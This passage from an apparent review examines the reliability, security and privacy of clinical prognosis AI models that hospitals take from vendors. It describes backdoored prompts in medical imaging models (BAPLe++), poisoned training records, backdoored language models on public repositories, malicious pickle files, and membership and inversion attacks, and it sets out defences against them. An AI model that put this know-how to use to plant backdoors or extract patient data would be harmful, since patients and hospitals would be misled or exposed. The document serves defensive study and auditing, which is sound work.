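A prediction can also cause the result that confirms it. If doctors and relatives end life support because the estimated risk of death is high, the patient dies and the records show a correct prediction. A sepsis alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason. Those orders complete the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, so the false alarm is recorded as correct.

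Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may have been inflated because clinicians at all four sites were already receiving the new model's alerts. They suggest the effect was small, since recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years and the new model replaced an older one that had been sending alerts in the same way.

Neither reason is conclusive. The rate could stay stable if some alerts prevented sepsis while others added false cases. The second reason implies only that the new model probably changed little compared with the old one, whose alerts had been influencing doctors for years.

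The silent tests at Mass General Brigham and Tufts are more reassuring. No clinician saw the new scores, so they could not affect treatment, and the AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86 fall within the range from the four live sites. The hospitals and methods differ too much to estimate any inflation, but a very large one seems unlikely. But silent testing cannot show whether the alerts help patients, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths.

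### Do foundation models hold up better?

Developers hope that pretraining on millions of patient histories will make a model less sensitive to practices specific to one hospital or year. Guo and colleagues cite earlier studies, several by their own group, in which EHR foundation models performed well despite changes over time and transferred to new populations and hospitals. They add that researchers running such tests generally assumed the new data would fit the old vocabulary.

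The PORTER experiment partly supports the optimistic view. PORTER was pretrained on children treated at SickKids, but it reached an AUROC of 0.823 on MIMIC-IV, whose patients were adults with a median age of 54. That was only 0.025 below a model pretrained on MIMIC-IV itself. The pretraining data ended in December 2024 and the SickKids test admissions began after March 2025, so the mean AUROC of 0.884 at SickKids shows that the model was still useful over the following year. It does not show how much accuracy the model had lost, because there was no comparable test on earlier admissions.

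CLMBR-T-Base did surprisingly well in UK Biobank with only a quarter of the recorded events. It scored higher than the locally trained count-based model at predicting new cases of 23 diseases (0.719 against 0.634) but lower at predicting hospital admission (0.689 against 0.709).

At Columbia, however, an imported model did worse than one trained locally. Pang and colleagues compared a model that another team had pretrained at Stanford with the same architecture pretrained on Columbia's own records. When the prediction heads had plentiful training data, the Stanford version had an average rank of 7.6 out of 8 (1 is best) for separating patients with an outcome from those without it. The Columbia version averaged 3.8, and the best simple model trained at Columbia averaged 3.4. On some tasks, such as predicting osteoporosis and a form of leukaemia, the imported model did worse than the simple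 ones. Pang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two sites' patients and to the model's fixed vocabulary, which lacked some of the events in Columbia's records.

The studies even disagree about rare diseases. Hegselmann and colleagues think the count-based model fell behind in UK Biobank because its decision trees struggled with rare outcomes. At Columbia, however, simple models often beat every foundation model on the rarer outcomes. The results may depend as much on the quality of the simple model as on that of the foundation model, and beating a weak simple model is little evidence that a foundation model is better.

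All three transfer experiments trained new prediction heads on patients from the receiving site, so they measure how well an encoder transfers to a hospital that has labelled local data and the staff to use them. None tested a complete foundation model, including its prediction head, as a supplier would deliver it.

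## What hospitals take on when they reuse vendor-supplied components

Hospitals often use scores, models or conversion tables that someone else built, and they take on any faults or tampering in those components. Their options for handling these problems depend on the form in which they receive the component.

### Five forms of reuse

In the simplest form of reuse, the vendor of the record system builds the model into its software, and staff see a finished score or an alert next to the patient's name. With a hosted model, the hospital sends a patient's event history to the supplier's servers and gets back a risk estimate or a vector. The hospital can also download a model's weights and run it on its own computers, or combine a supplier's frozen encoder with a prediction head trained on its own patients. The smallest of these components is a code map, such as the table that converts pharmacy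 identifiers to ATC codes for ETHOS.

| Form of reuse | What the hospital can see | What it can test | What it can change | What it can roll back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished score | The score, sometimes the main inputs | Past scores against outcomes | Alert threshold, sometimes the fit to local patients | The alert; the model only if the vendor offers an older version |
| Hosted model | The histories it sends and the answers | Real and invented histories, within usage limits | What it sends and how it uses the answer | Nothing, unless the vendor keeps old versions running |
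| Downloaded weights | All the files, but often not the training data | Anything, as often as it likes | Everything | Any saved copy |
| Frozen encoder, local head | The head; the encoder only if downloaded | Both parts together | The head | The head, together with its matching encoder |
| Supplied code map | Every line | Every line | Every line | The previous file, if the original codes still exist |

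These are typical arrangements, and a contract may allow more or less.

The form in which a vendor supplies a model affects whether a hospital can check it by adding each token in turn to 1,000 test histories and looking for jumps in predicted risk. This check requires 4.5 million predictions. A hospital that has downloaded the weights can run them as fast as its computing power allows. A hosted model that accepted ten requests a second would need about five days, and a generative model that simulated 100 futures per request would have to produce 450 million futures. If the vendor supplies only a finished score, the hospital usually can't run the check unless the vendor also provides a test copy of the record system where staff can enter invented diagnoses.

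Downloading a model also moves some duties to the hospital. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cloud provider's terms of service and usage logs do not carry over to a local copy. The paper is about generative AI in general, but the point applies to prognosis models. If an attacker tries hundreds of versions of one patient's record, as in the method of Ye and colleagues, a hosted service logs the queries, but a local copy does so only if the hospital has set up its own logging.

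A frozen encoder and its local head have to stay matched. Suppose the encoder describes each patient with two numbers, and the head has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −2. A patient with the vector (1, 2) gets a sum of −2 and a risk of 12%. The supplier then releases a new encoder that is just as accurate but stores the same two facts in the opposite order. The patient's vector becomes (2, 1), the sum becomes 1 and the risk rises to 73%, without any tampering. The hospital has to retrain the head whenever the encoder changes, and keep the old encoder and head if it wants to be able to go back to the old version.

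A code map is the only one of these components that a medical coder with no training in machine learning can check line by line. The check is slow, since UK Biobank alone uses 50,702 codes. A hospital can easily go back to an earlier map if it kept the original codes, but if it stored only the converted ones, the wrong conversions stay in its patients' histories.

### How many hospitals use predictive models, and how many test them

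The best figures come from a yearly survey of US hospitals by the American Hospital Association. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 responses from 2025, weighted to represent acute-care hospitals nationally. They found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI. (One sentence in the paper gives 66%, but the tables and the conclusion give 69%.)

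Of these hospitals, 74% had models from their record vendor, 68% had models from another company and 55% had models of their own. The shares overlap because hospitals averaged about two kinds of source. Richwine and colleagues suspect that most hospitals reporting self-developed AI of any kind had modified commercial models.

The 2024 figure was 71%, but this is not evidence of a decline, because it covered only models connected to the record system. The 2025 figure for those models is 57%, which is not comparable with the 71% either, because the survey changed its questions and the two analyses treated "don't know" answers differently. Richwine and colleagues counted these answers as not using AI, whereas the 2024 analysis excluded them.

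A hospital with several suppliers rarely has two tools that predict the same thing. In *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Chen and Yan (2026) used the same survey to count the predictive functions for which a hospital had tools from both its record vendor and another source. The average was 1.21 out of seven. Even within one function, the two tools may predict different things, because the survey includes both sepsis and falls under predicting risks for inpatients.

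Neither analysis reports how many hospitals tested their models in 2025. The most recent figures, from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), are for 2024. Among hospitals with predictive models, 70.7% had checked most or all of them for accuracy, up from 62.6% a year earlier, and 56.9% had checked most or all of them for bias, up from 45%. About 58% monitored their models after introducing them.

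*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey counted testing as local if it used data from the hospital or from its health system. About 71% of US hospitals belong to a system. A small rural hospital can therefore truthfully report local testing even if every test patient was in a city hospital a hundred miles away.

Hospitals that rely most on vendors probably test their models least. According to MedTech Dive's report on a study of the 2023 survey, hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to evaluate models locally for accuracy and bias. Building a model may encourage testing, or these hospitals may employ more specialists.

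Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a steep rise in one year may partly reflect how the survey recorded answers. Still, a hospital that doesn't know who developed its model would not know whom to ask about a fault. These figures describe the United States and may not hold elsewhere.

### Epic's foundation models

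A record vendor can train on far more patients than any hospital can. Epic collects de-identified records from 310 customer health systems in a database called Cosmos. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes CoMET, a family of models that Epic developed with researchers from Yale and Microsoft. These models process event histories as tokens and simulate possible futures, much as ETHOS does. They were trained on Cosmos data covering 118 million patients and 115 billion events.

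Epic now calls its models of this kind Curiosity. Researchers at organisations in Cosmos have had access to the first series since February 2026, according to *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026), which describes the second version. The new model is larger, accepts longer histories, can predict death and extends clinical prediction to children. It also estimates readmission, length of stay, laboratory values and new diseases.

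Epic (2026) describes researchers as querying Curiosity, which suggests that Epic hosts the model and keeps the weights. It is less clear how far Curiosity has reached patient care. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* reports that an executive at Epic's 2026 user meeting described it as part of "a single integrated system" with the company's AI assistants for clinicians and patients, so Epic seems to be aiming for clinical use.

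Another Cosmos tool, already closer to use in patient care, shows clinicians which diagnoses and treatments were common among similar patients. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reports that 60 early-adopter organisations have found it useful. The article does not link this tool to Curiosity, but a systematic error in the Cosmos data could affect both.

### One release, many hospitals

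Wong and colleagues counted 731 hospitals using the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Because of local retraining, the copies were not all identical, but they shared software, so a mistake in how that software handles blood pressure could affect every one of them. More than 85% of Epic's customers use its AI in some capacity, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. That figure includes tools for notes and billing, so it overstates the use of risk models, but it gives an idea of how many hospitals one company can supply.

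A fault in a foundation model can also affect several prediction tasks at once. If the embedding table has a wrong row for a rare code, the estimates for death, readmission and length of stay can all be wrong for the same patients. These estimates might still agree with one another, so a clinician who compared them might not notice the fault.

If 20 hospitals test the same model separately, they are likely to catch a serious fault that affects many patients, but they can all miss a rare one. Suppose the model gives a falsely low risk of death to one patient in 10,000, and each hospital tests it on 5,000 patients. The 20 tests together would include about ten affected patients. About 12 hospitals would have none, six would have one and two would have more. One missed death among 5,000 patients looks like an ordinary error, so all 20 hospitals would probably approve the model. Someone who pooled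 the ten cases might notice that the patients had a diagnosis in common.

Hospitals that run separate tests can also miss the same error if their tests depend on the same faulty component. Suppose a vendor's code map converts one of the codes for sepsis into a code for an ordinary infection. Patients with that code are not counted as sepsis cases, so a model that gave them a low risk appears to have been right. Every hospital that uses the map to identify its test cases gets the same reassuring result. To find the error, a hospital would need outcomes determined without the map, for example by having a clinician review a sample of charts.

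### Two routes for a tampered component

*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) examines how a tampered component could reach the users of medical foundation models that match medical images with written descriptions. A user adapts such a model to a task by placing a short list of learned vectors, called a prompt, before the name of each diagnosis. The model itself stays unchanged.

The first route is a malicious service provider. The user sends it clean, labelled images and receives a prompt that performs the task but contains a backdoor. The second is a public repository such as Hugging Face, where the attacker publishes the prompt and users combine it with their own copy of the model. In either case, checking the model's weights would not reveal the backdoor, because the attacker has not changed them.

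The team tested four models, each on three collections of chest X-rays or tissue images. They trained the prompts on 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of the data. The attack success rate ranged from 82% to 100% across the 12 combinations. In 11 of them, accuracy on clean images was at most three percentage points lower than with an untampered prompt. In the twelfth, it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%, which a hospital might notice if it knew what accuracy to expect. The figures for untampered prompts come from an earlier paper and the others from new training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

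The trigger used by Khan and colleagues combines faint noise, added to each image, with a small fixed patch. They call the trigger imperceptible, which is true of the noise, but a radiologist might question the patch.

Prompts and triggers were also moved from one model to another without adjustment. Of the two models that work with chest X-rays, a backdoor made for MedCLIP stayed almost fully effective in BioMedCLIP, but one made for BioMedCLIP lost much of its strength in MedCLIP. Between the two tissue models, the result depended on the dataset. Where the backdoor transferred best, the borrowed prompt's accuracy on images without the trigger differed substantially from that of a prompt trained for the receiving model, so an ordinary accuracy test might have led the user to reject it.

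The team partly repaired the damage by training a new prompt on a small clean dataset while pushing it away from the infected prompt. In the best case this lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 5.1%, but in the worst case the rate was still 67%. A hospital with enough clean images for the repair could instead ignore the supplied prompt and train its own. The paper's tables of defences don't include this option.

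A hospital could get a prediction head, an embedding table or a code map for an event-history model from a dishonest contractor or a public website. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) describes similar risks for medical language models. An attacker can upload a model that does well on benchmarks but contains a backdoor triggered by particular medical codes or symptom phrases. Small add-on files called adapters can carry a backdoor into many applications as users share and combine them. According to this review, public repositories still lack strong proof of origin, digital signing and automated checks for backdoors.

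The success rates in *BAPLe++* are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on event-history models. Khan and colleagues' attacker makes tiny changes to an image at prediction time, which is impossible with medical codes. The attack also uses learned text prompts, which most event-history models do not have. An attack built for one event-history model would often fail on another because their vocabularies differ, unless the models share vectors such as those from MedRep.

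### Files that run code when opened

Hospitals need different defences against tampered models, which give wrong estimates, and malicious model files, which can compromise the computers that open them. An attacker can deliver both through the same supply routes.

Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save neural networks, can store a model's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding it. An attacker can add instructions that run when an engineer loads the file, before the model makes any predictions. These instructions could copy patient records or give an outsider access to the hospital's network. Some downloads carry the same risk more openly, because they include code that the user has to run to build the model.

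A hospital can avoid most of this danger by accepting model files only in formats such as safetensors, which store numbers and labels but no executable code. It can also open new files first on an isolated computer that holds no patient data. IT staff can take both precautions without knowing medicine or machine learning. With a hosted model, the hospital never opens the file, so the supplier bears this risk.

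None of these precautions helps against a tampered embedding row, because the row is a list of valid numbers in a harmless file. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that an attacker can edit a language model from a public repository without changing its benchmark scores. Conversely, a file could contain an accurate, untampered model and still steal data when someone opens it.

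### Silent updates

A hospital's own test of a model applies only to the version tested. Epic says it designed Curiosity to improve as the company adds more data, so the model's estimates will change over time. Epic's releases have separate names, so users can tell them apart, but a supplier of a hosted model could replace it without notice. The hospital would then keep using an alert threshold chosen for the old version.

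A hospital can check for unannounced changes to a vendor's model by submitting the same test histories every week and comparing the answers. If the model normally gives the same answer to the same history, any difference reveals a change. The comparison is harder for models that simulate patients' futures, because their answers vary by chance. If the true risk is 27% and the model simulates 100 futures, repeated estimates will mostly fall between 18% and 36%. The average over 400 such patients varies by less than half a percentage point either way, so the hospital would notice a broad shift but would probably miss a newly planted backdoor.

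### Vendor accounts and contract limits

Vendors often need remote access to the systems they maintain. An intruder with a stolen support account could reach every hospital that account serves. An intruder inside the vendor's release system could do more harm by sending out a tampered model as an official update. The update would have a valid digital signature, because the signature shows only that the vendor released the file and that nobody has altered it since.

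Hospitals can get some protection by staggering updates. If a few install each update two weeks before the rest, obvious faults affect fewer hospitals. However, the rest also get repairs two weeks late, and the first group would probably not notice a rare backdoor.

A vendor's contract can make a model harder to inspect by keeping the weights and training data secret, limiting the number of test queries or forbidding customers to publish what they find. The vendor may have legitimate reasons for some of these terms. Weights can reveal information about the patients in the training data, and the evasion attack by Sun and colleagues depended on access to the model's internals. It is hard to judge how common such terms are. The survey questions that Richwine and colleagues reproduce cover who developed a hospital's models, but not the contract terms.

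Goh and colleagues propose a division of labour for language models that would also suit risk models. The developer or vendor documents where the model and its training data came from. The hospital's IT security team verifies this record and the tests for backdoors, and a clinical governance committee oversees the evaluation of clinical performance. This arrangement depends on the vendor handing over the documents, which a hospital can most easily demand before it signs the contract.

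Hospitals may not have much bargaining power. In a survey of just over 60 senior IT leaders at US health systems, 74% named reliance on their record vendor as an obstacle to their AI plans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* (2026). The survey is weak evidence because it was small and came from Qventus, which sells AI products to hospitals.

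### Where vendors have the advantage

A hospital that avoids vendors has to do their work itself, and may do it less well. A large vendor can employ full-time security staff and spread the cost over hundreds of customers. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in a larger system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have self-developed predictive models, after adjusting for size and finances. This suggests that building a model takes resources that many independent hospitals lack. For a small hospital without data scientists, a vendor's model is probably safer against ordinary mistakes and crude attacks, although the hospital would have little defence if someone tampered with the model at the vendor.

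Vendors can also test on far more patients than hospitals can. A code found in one patient in 10,000 would appear in about 11,800 of the 118 million histories used in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. A vendor that held back a tenth of those patients for testing could check the estimates for that code, while a hospital with 5,000 test patients would often have none with the code. Epic is therefore better placed than its customers to find the kind of fault that 20 separate hospital tests would miss, if it checks rare codes individually.

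A vendor's published results may not hold elsewhere, even with more data. In the Northwell meta-analysis covered by TechTarget, three of Epic's five models performed below the confidence intervals Epic had reported. Epic itself advises customers to validate models locally.

Another advantage is that a vendor can fix a fault once for all its customers, as Epic did when it improved its sepsis model. A hospital with its own model would have had to find the weakness, collect the data and retrain the model alone. But a fix helps only the hospitals that install it, and more than 100 organisations still had Epic's first version three years after the second came out. If Epic had hosted the model centrally, it could have replaced the old version everywhere on the same day, but the same control would have let it change the model without telling hospitals.

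## Patient information that a shared model can reveal

A prognosis model can reveal information about the patients whose records trained it, even if nobody releases those records. During training, some parameter adjustments may fit one patient rather than patients in general, which researchers call memorisation. This creates a privacy risk when outsiders can send patient histories to the model and read its output.

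### Three questions an outsider could ask

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a patient's record was in a model's training data, usually by relying on models being slightly more confident about records they were trained on. The harm depends on whose records those were. If a large hospital trained the model on all its patients, finding someone in the training data shows only that they went there. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives a worse example, in which a model predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, so finding someone in the training data reveals that they have cancer.

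An outsider who knows part of a patient's history could try to recover a sensitive diagnosis, such as HIV or alcohol abuse, by entering that history into a generative model and checking whether the diagnosis appears in the simulated future.

An outsider may try to reconstruct a patient's record by entering the start of the history and seeing whether the model reproduces the rest. Removing names does not prevent this, because a short run of clinical events is often unique to one person.

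### Why a correct answer may be ordinary inference

Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a 36-year-old patient who has tuberculosis. A good model should suggest tuberculosis if the patient's history includes weight loss and a cough. If the history contains only high blood pressure and knee pain, the same output would suggest that the model had memorised this patient's diagnosis.

Researchers can estimate how much of an attack's success comes from memorisation by running the same attack on similar held-out patients, whose records were not in the training data. If the model produces the correct diagnosis for 16% of both training and held-out patients, memorisation explains none of the average success. If it does so for 30% of training patients and 16% of held-out patients, memorisation explains about 14 percentage points.

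This comparison measures only the risk added by contributing a record. An employer who obtained part of someone's medical history could still use a model to infer a likely diagnosis, whether or not that person's record was in the training data.

### Tests on generated records and embeddings

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on EHRMamba2, which can generate future events and also output an embedding, the vector its encoder produces for a patient's whole history. They chose this model partly because its training data, MIMIC-IV, are available to researchers. Most released models are trained on private records, so outsiders cannot tell which patients were included.

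One test removed all codes directly related to a sensitive condition from the prompt, then measured how well the generated events predicted that condition.

| Sensitive condition | AUROC, age only | AUROC, first 10 codes | AUROC, first 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.672 | 0.742 |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.706 | 0.751 |
| Mental illness | 0.604 | 0.669 | 0.724 |

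Scores would rise like this in any useful model, and the results include no held-out group for comparison. The test flagged a patient when the condition appeared in more than 30% of simulated futures. With only a patient's age, it flagged nobody. With 50 codes, it flagged 202 patients for mental illness and was correct for 72% of them, but it found only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis.

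Some flagged cases had an obvious medical explanation. The model predicted HIV for one patient whose history included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. Another patient was a 48-year-old who had gone to an emergency department after falls and was soon discharged. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the simulated futures, barely above the threshold. Tonekaboni and colleagues counted this as a failed test because they saw no relevant clue, but falls are a reasonable clue to heavy drinking.

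The team investigated such cases by changing only the patient's age. A sharp drop in the model's estimate after a small change in age would suggest that the model had memorised one person. In the published examples, predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, and the estimate for alcohol abuse fell at much older ages. General medical patterns could explain both results.

The team also measured how closely generated histories matched real ones. The closest matches consisted mostly of common laboratory tests with normal results, from which an outsider would learn little.

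Classifiers trained to detect sensitive diagnoses from embeddings performed at or slightly above chance, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. This is weak reassurance, because the same model's generated events gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75 from the same number of codes. Many of the classifiers scored exactly 0.500, with an AUPRC equal to the condition's frequency, as they would if they gave every patient the same score, so the classifiers may have failed to learn. A membership test on 10,000 samples, using 1,024 tokens from each history, found no significant difference between training and held-out patients.

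Tonekaboni and colleagues single out two groups for extra care because they are easier to identify if information leaks: patients with a diagnosis or procedure that occurs only once in the training data, and patients over 85, who make up about 5% of MIMIC-IV. The tests did not show that the model had memorised more about either group. For the over-85s, no prediction reached the 30% threshold. Two of the rare codes gave worrying results, but these codes, for a mild manic episode and dependence on sedatives, nearly state the sensitive condition that the test was looking for.

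### Random labels as a control

Stibbe and colleagues trained a model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each history. Such planted data are called canaries. Nothing else in a patient's history predicts the label, so the model cannot infer it from medical patterns and can do better than chance only by memorising it.

| Model | AUROC, training patients | AUROC, held-out patients |
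|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| At its best validation score | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The overfitted model shows that the test detects strong memorisation. The full model's score of 0.549 is clearly above chance but of little use against an individual. At that stage, the model gave a probability above 55% to the correct label for 30,529 patients and to the wrong label for 22,311. It gave either label a probability above 75% for only two patients, and for one of them that label was wrong.

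The team ran two further tests on a matching model without the labels. In the first, they gave the model up to 400 tokens of a patient's history and had it predict the next 100. With at least 320 tokens of context, it was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for training patients than for held-out patients, a difference of less than one correct token per patient.

In the second test, the team took 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients diagnosed with depression, entered just enough of each history to make it unique, and generated 20 continuations. When the model had its best validation score, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients. For similar patients without depression, the figures were 11.0% and 12.0%. The model could therefore infer depression to some extent, but training on a patient's record gave it no measurable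 advantage.

This null result applies to one small model, one hospital's data, one diagnosis and an attacker who uses short prompts. About a third of patients with depression first had the code after the thousandth token of their history. The attack generated at most 1,000 tokens, so it may have stopped before reaching the code for many of them. The confidence interval is also compatible with training patients being exposed up to 1.6 percentage points more often. The random labels show that the model can retain a meaningless fact about a patient, but they do not establish that it leaks clinical facts.

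As with rare backdoors, a sample of 300 would probably miss cases that occur in only one patient in 10,000.

### A safe average can hide exposed patients

Knolle and colleagues looked for those rare cases with membership attacks on seven medical datasets. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then compared a model's confidence about a record when it had been trained on that record (mean *m₁*, standard deviation *s₁*) with its confidence when it had not (*m₀*, *s₀*). The attack's AUROC for that record is

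AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 0.5, means of 1.1 and 1.0 give an AUROC of 0.56, while means of 2.0 and 1.0 give 0.92.

In every dataset, the attack was almost always right about a few patients, although its average success was close to chance. For example, if 10 patients in 10,000 have an AUROC of 1.0 and the rest have 0.5, the average is 0.5005.

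The MIMIC-IV-ED dataset contains emergency department records from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. The models used 64 features to predict whether a patient would be admitted. Some patients kept high scores even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Among the most vulnerable 1% of records, the share from patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes, was 126% higher than in the whole dataset. A Medicaid patient's record therefore had about a 2.3% chance of being in that group. The share was 31% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for patients with cancer.

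Smaller groups tended to face more risk across the datasets, but the correlation was weak to moderate. Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues found in *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized* that the rarest class was not the most memorised in fine-tuned medical image models. Rarity alone is therefore only a rough guide to who needs protection.

Larger models exposed more people. In a set of skin photographs, the attack reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 for about one in ten images when the model was a large pretrained transformer, but for none when it was a small network. These models were image classifiers, and Knolle and colleagues did not test generative models, but the result is still a reason not to assume that Stibbe and colleagues' findings hold for a vendor's much larger model.

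### Membership tests on heart tracings

Developers also share pretrained encoders for electrocardiograms (ECGs), and three studies from 2026 tested whether attackers could identify the people in the training data. The source of the comparison patients explains the apparent contradictions in their results.

Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested four encoders on five datasets in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026). Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues trained two models on more than a million tracings and tested them in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026).

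| Study | Source of people outside the training data | AUROC of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Other datasets | 0.51 to 1.00, using embeddings |
| Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues | The training hospital | Below 0.6 |
| Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues | MIMIC-IV and UK Biobank | Above 0.95 |
| Knolle and colleagues | The training dataset | Near chance on average, near 1 for a few patients |

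Wang and colleagues' perfect scores came from the two encoders trained by contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same tracing similar vectors. The attacker measured how close a person's vector was to those of known training participants. Someone from the same hospital who was not in the training data would probably have a close vector too. The datasets also differed in recording equipment and original sampling rate, which ranged from 128 to 1,000 measurements a second. Converting them to a common rate may have left detectable traces.

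Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and argue that revealing which institution contributed data is itself a privacy risk. That is fair, but someone who already has a person's ECG may know where it was recorded. The perfect scores also occurred only in small datasets. Detection rates such as 0.333 and 0.571 (four out of seven) suggest that some test groups contained only a handful of people, too few to verify the study's target false-alarm rate of 1%.

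Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues' results support the simpler explanation that these attacks mostly detect the dataset. But their score below 0.6 is an average, so a few patients could still be exposed. Knolle and colleagues' design addresses both problems, but they tested a diagnostic classifier, not a reusable encoder.

Membership tests also miss other risks. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model*, report that an attacker can rebuild an ECG from the embedding that a cloud service returns. This threatens patients whose ECGs a hospital sends to the service, even if the model has memorised no patient's data. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), which concerns encoders for brain recordings, treats raw-data copying, membership, identity and personal attributes as questions that each need a separate test.

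### Protections and their costs

Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the finished model, mainly by adding random noise to each update. A number, ε, sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance. With ε = 1, an attacker who mistakes 1% of outsiders for training patients can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of the real ones. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, and the limit at the same false-alarm rate is nearly 100%.

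The guarantee also weakens for patients with several records. For five records and ε = 1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. Knolle and colleagues found that stronger protection reduced the attack's success, but at ε = 1 its success against some patients still exceeded the limit calculated for a single record. They conclude that developers need to apply the guarantee to all of a patient's records together. Event-history models can also train on many examples from one patient. Cutting the longest history in Stibbe and colleagues' data into pieces of 2,048 tokens would produce 109 training examples.

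The noise that private training adds to hide individual patients also hides patterns that only a few patients share. The model learns a rare code's embedding from very few patient histories, so private training could make estimates worse for people who have that code. Knolle and colleagues cite research in which strong privacy reduced accuracy only slightly, but they also say some trade-off is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Both can be true because a model's average AUROC may barely change while its estimates for a rare disease get worse. Neither Tonekaboni and colleagues nor Stibbe and colleagues trained a private version of their model, so their studies don't show how much private training affects accuracy in event-history models.

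A vendor can instead keep the weights on its own servers. This prevents attacks that need the model's internals, but a usage limit would not stop the membership attack that Knolle and colleagues studied, which needs only one prediction per target record. Training a model across several hospitals without pooling their records would not stop it either, because the attack targets the finished model.

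Withholding the weights also stops hospitals from inspecting the embedding table and encoder for tampering. Outside privacy tests are even harder, because a tester needs to know which patients were in the training data, and the random-label test requires training another model. For Epic's Curiosity models, only Epic or someone it admits could run such tests. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues released their weights, which lets anyone examine or attack the models, and they cannot take the copies back. A vendor could instead give an independent auditor confidential access to the weights, along with lists of training and held-out patients from the same hospitals.

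## Detecting and removing tampering

A hospital or an auditor can look for tampering in a model's files, its training records and its behaviour. The table lists the main checks in roughly the order a hospital could use them.

| Check | Access needed | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash or signature | The files, plus the supplier's hash or public key | Changes made after release | Tampering before release |
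| Provenance record | The supplier's documents | Unknown data sources, undocumented changes | False or incomplete entries |
| Checks on training records | The training data | Impossible values, repeated patterns, contradictory outcomes | Changes that resemble ordinary care |
| Embedding-table inspection | The weights | An odd row for a common code | A backdoor in the encoder |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Both sets of files | Unexplained changes between versions | A backdoor present in both |
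| Trigger search | Usually the weights, plus sample patients | Small patterns that control the output | Triggers unlike those the search can represent |
| Code-by-code test | Permission to submit invented histories | Single codes with an outsized effect | Most combinations of codes |

A hospital that receives only a final score can run few of these checks itself, so it has to rely on the vendor or an auditor.

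### Checking the files

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing one number in an embedding table produces a completely different hash, so a hospital can detect tampering by comparing the hash of the file it received with the one the supplier published. The published hash should arrive by a separate route, because an intruder who can replace a model on a download page can probably replace the hash next to it. A digital signature avoids this problem as long as the supplier keeps its signing key secret.

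The check has to include every file that affects the estimate. It should also run each time the system loads the model, since someone with access to the hospital's servers could alter a file long after delivery. This adds little delay. The model that Stibbe and colleagues trained would take up about 200 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and an ordinary computer can hash that in about a second.

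A matching hash shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but the release itself may contain a backdoor. Shen and colleagues published a backdoored language model on Hugging Face and reported it to the company, which confirmed the threat. Anyone who downloaded that model would have had a file with a matching hash. Safe file formats, described earlier, do not rule out a backdoor either.

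A provenance record lists where the training data came from, which software processed them and who changed the model afterwards. Abtahi and colleagues recommend it as the main defence against a compromised supplier, backed by attack tests before deployment. A dishonest supplier can sign a false record, so the record is weak proof that nobody has tampered with a model. It is more useful after an incident, because investigators who discover that a data source was poisoned can look up which models used it.

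### Checking the training records

Only someone who holds the training data can check them, which usually means the developer or a hospital that trains on its own patients.

Simple rules can flag impossible records, such as an adult whose height changes from hour to hour, but they would probably miss the more realistic offsets that Joe and colleagues used as a trigger in 2021. Rules can also check outcomes against independent sources, for example, recorded deaths against bills and discharge papers. This is a stronger check because the backdoor attacks on hospital records described earlier all relied on false outcomes.

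Comparing missing-value patterns with normal ones may or may not detect tampering, depending on how they are compared. A screen that flags the least similar 25% of genuine pairs would have flagged only 19% of the pairs that included a pattern Joe and colleagues generated for their 2022 attack.

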